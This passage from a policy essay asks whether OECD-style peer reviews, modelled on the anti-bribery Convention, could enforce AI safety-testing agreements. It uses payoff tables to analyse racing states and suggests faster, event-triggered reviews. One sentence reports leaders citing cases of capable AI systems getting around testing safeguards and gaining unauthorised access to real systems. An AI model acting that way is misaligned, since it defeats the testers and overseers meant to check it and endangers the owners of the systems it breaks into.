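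National security would be a bigger obstacle than it was in the BAE case, because AI often has a real connection with it. The same model may write advertising copy and search for weaknesses in an enemy's computers. The AI Act already excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wanted to exempt its leading developer from testing would have a much better argument than Britain's ministers had in 2006.

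Harm from AI is also harder to reverse than harm from bribery. A court can take back the profits of a bribe, and a ministry can hold a new tender. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can make and keep a copy. The Paris signatories acknowledge the risk that people will strip the safeguards from such models. A review that finds faults years later can still deter future bribery, but it may come too late to prevent the most serious AI accident.

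### The payoffs with a larger prize and a third state

Suppose the prize is a lead in AI worth 10,000 instead of a contract worth 100. States A and B can each enforce the testing rule or let their developers skip it. A developer that skips the tests always beats one that runs them, but it also exposes its own country to accidents, with an average loss of 2,000. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

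| | B enforces | B lets developers skip |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | A 5,000, B 5,000 | A 0, B 8,000 |
| **A lets developers skip** | A 8,000, B 0 | A 3,000, B 3,000 |

Every figure is 100 times the one in the bribery example, so if the states compete repeatedly, each still has to give the next contest a weight of at least 0.6. But the penalty needed to prevent cheating has risen from 30 to 3,000, and a reprimand is no more embarrassing when the prize is larger. A reprimand that lowered a government's payoff by 40 would have been enough to prevent cheating over the contract, but here it would offset little more than 1% of the gain from cheating.

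The expected loss from accidents matters as much as the prize. For a prize *V* and an expected loss *c*, the weight required is 1 − 2*c*/*V*. If A's leaders expect a loss of 500, they need a weight of 0.9, so cooperation becomes much harder. If they expect a loss above 5,000, they do better to enforce regardless of what B does, and no treaty is needed. Reviews and shared test results could therefore encourage enforcement by convincing governments that the danger is greater than they thought, even if nobody fears the criticism. Reassuring test results could discourage it.

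The race may also end soon, which would make future cooperation count for less. Each new generation of models can be treated as another contest, with some chance every year that one developer pulls so far ahead that the race is over. A government that values each year at 95% of the one before then gives next year a weight *w* equal to 0.95 times the chance that the race continues. If a lapse stays hidden for *T* years, after which the other state stops enforcing too, honesty is the better choice only when *w* to the power *T* is at least 0.6.

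| Chance each year that the race ends | Longest a lapse can stay hidden before cheating pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | Just under 10 years |
| 20% | 22 months |
| 40% | 11 months |
| 60% | 6 months |

Phase 4 of the bribery reviews took about ten years, which exceeds even the limit in the top row. With a 20% chance that the race ends, reviews every two years would narrowly miss the limit. The OECD's 39-week review would meet an 11-month limit only if it began within about two months of the lapse. The true limits are probably shorter, because a state that cheats is also more likely to be ahead when the race ends.

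A third state, C, might stay outside the agreement and always let its developers skip the tests. If A and B both enforce the tests, C wins and they get nothing. If only A stops enforcing them, it has an even chance of beating C, and that chance is worth 3,000 after allowing for accidents. If both stop, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth about 1,333.

Adding C changes the basic result. With two states, both preferred joint enforcement to both abandoning the rule, so each had a reason to accept a penalty that would hold it to the rule. With C in the race, A and B each get 1,333 if they both abandon the rule and nothing if they both keep it. More patience or quicker reviews would not help, because the agreement is no longer in its members' interest. Bribery studies found signs that business shifted to companies outside the Convention, but losing a contract matters less than losing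 the race to build advanced AI.

The result depends on C being able to win. Suppose C is so far behind that it has no chance of winning if A and B both skip the tests, and some chance *p* if both enforce them. Enforcing is then worth 5,000 × (1 − *p*) to each of A and B, compared with 3,000 if both skip, so the agreement is still worthwhile if *p* is below 40%. Bessent thinks that China's own chips are probably many years behind. If he is right about what that means for China's models, the United States could take the risk of adopting safety rules without waiting for China, though he doesn't draw that conclusion.

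### The case for trying reviews

The Working Group has to watch thousands of exporters in dozens of countries, and many bribes are never discovered. But only a few companies can afford the computers that train a frontier model, so reviewers of an AI agreement could look at how a government treated every important release instead of relying on the cases that journalists happened to find.

Reviewers under an AI agreement would also have more to read than the Working Group, which relies heavily on press reports and governments' own figures. They could compare a developer's published safety framework with outside test results and incident reports, and ask the regulator about every difference. The OECD's collection of company reports could serve as a first questionnaire, although the reports are unverified.

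Governments also have a selfish reason to test AI systems. Most of the harm from a foreign bribe occurs abroad, but an AI system that breaks into computers may break into those of its developer's own country. The leaders who signed the September call cited recent cases of capable systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The US-China incident channel also suggests self-interest, since the two governments disagree about global rules but still wanted to be able to warn each other.

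Regular meetings may be worth having even if they put no pressure on states. Officials who had spent years comparing test results would know whom to call when a model did something alarming, and whether to believe the answer. But the Working Group built that trust mostly among allied democracies. I don't think anyone should be confident about whether it would develop between American and Chinese officials who suspect each other of spying.

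A group of willing states could start without the United States and China. According to the Dutch government, Britain, France, Canada and Japan all signed the Paris Call, and they could review one another's testing rules next year. As with bribery, a non-binding stage would probably show them which definitions did not work. In the three-state example, such a group would do nothing to slow C, so its value would be in having a tested procedure ready if the United States and China ever wanted one.

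### What would have to change

The following changes are inferences from the bribery record and the example, except where a source proposes them.

The timing of reviews would have to change most. A review should start in response to an event, such as the release of a much more capable model or a serious incident, and end within weeks. The September call proposes something similar, an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Reviews this fast would require permanent staff who already know each country's laws, because a team assembled from busy ministries could not work that quickly. Slower reviews of legislation could continue alongside them.

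Reviewers would need evidence that does not come from the government under review. The September signatories want independent evaluators to have "sufficient access" to models. But access is a sensitive matter because the examiners would often come from a rival state. Rivalry already complicated France's review of Britain, and an American examiner inside a Chinese laboratory would raise much stronger suspicions. A neutral technical staff could run the tests and pass on only the results, although both governments would first have to agree on who is neutral.

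An AI treaty would also need a different rule for when it enters into force. The Convention's rule required ratification by enough large exporters, but not by any particular one. If an AI treaty only required a certain number of countries, it could take effect without the United States and China, the two leaders, and its members would then be in the position of A and B. The treaty could instead require both countries to ratify, but then either could block it, which the bribery negotiators took care to avoid.

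Consensus minus one would probably fail in a group divided between two powers, since each would have at least one ally willing to block a critical report. A two-thirds vote would remove that veto, or the technical staff could publish their findings without any vote. An exception for national security seems unavoidable, but the examiners in the BAE case showed how to limit it. A government that invoked it would have to show that it had looked for alternatives, such as testing the model in a secure facility. Reviewers could check this without seeing the model.

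The more a state stands to gain from advanced AI, the larger the penalty would have to be, and limits on chip sales are the only existing measure that might be large enough. The United States currently applies these limits to China regardless of how carefully Chinese developers test their models. The limits could encourage testing only if Washington offered to relax them in return, but AsiaOne reports that it tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen summit.
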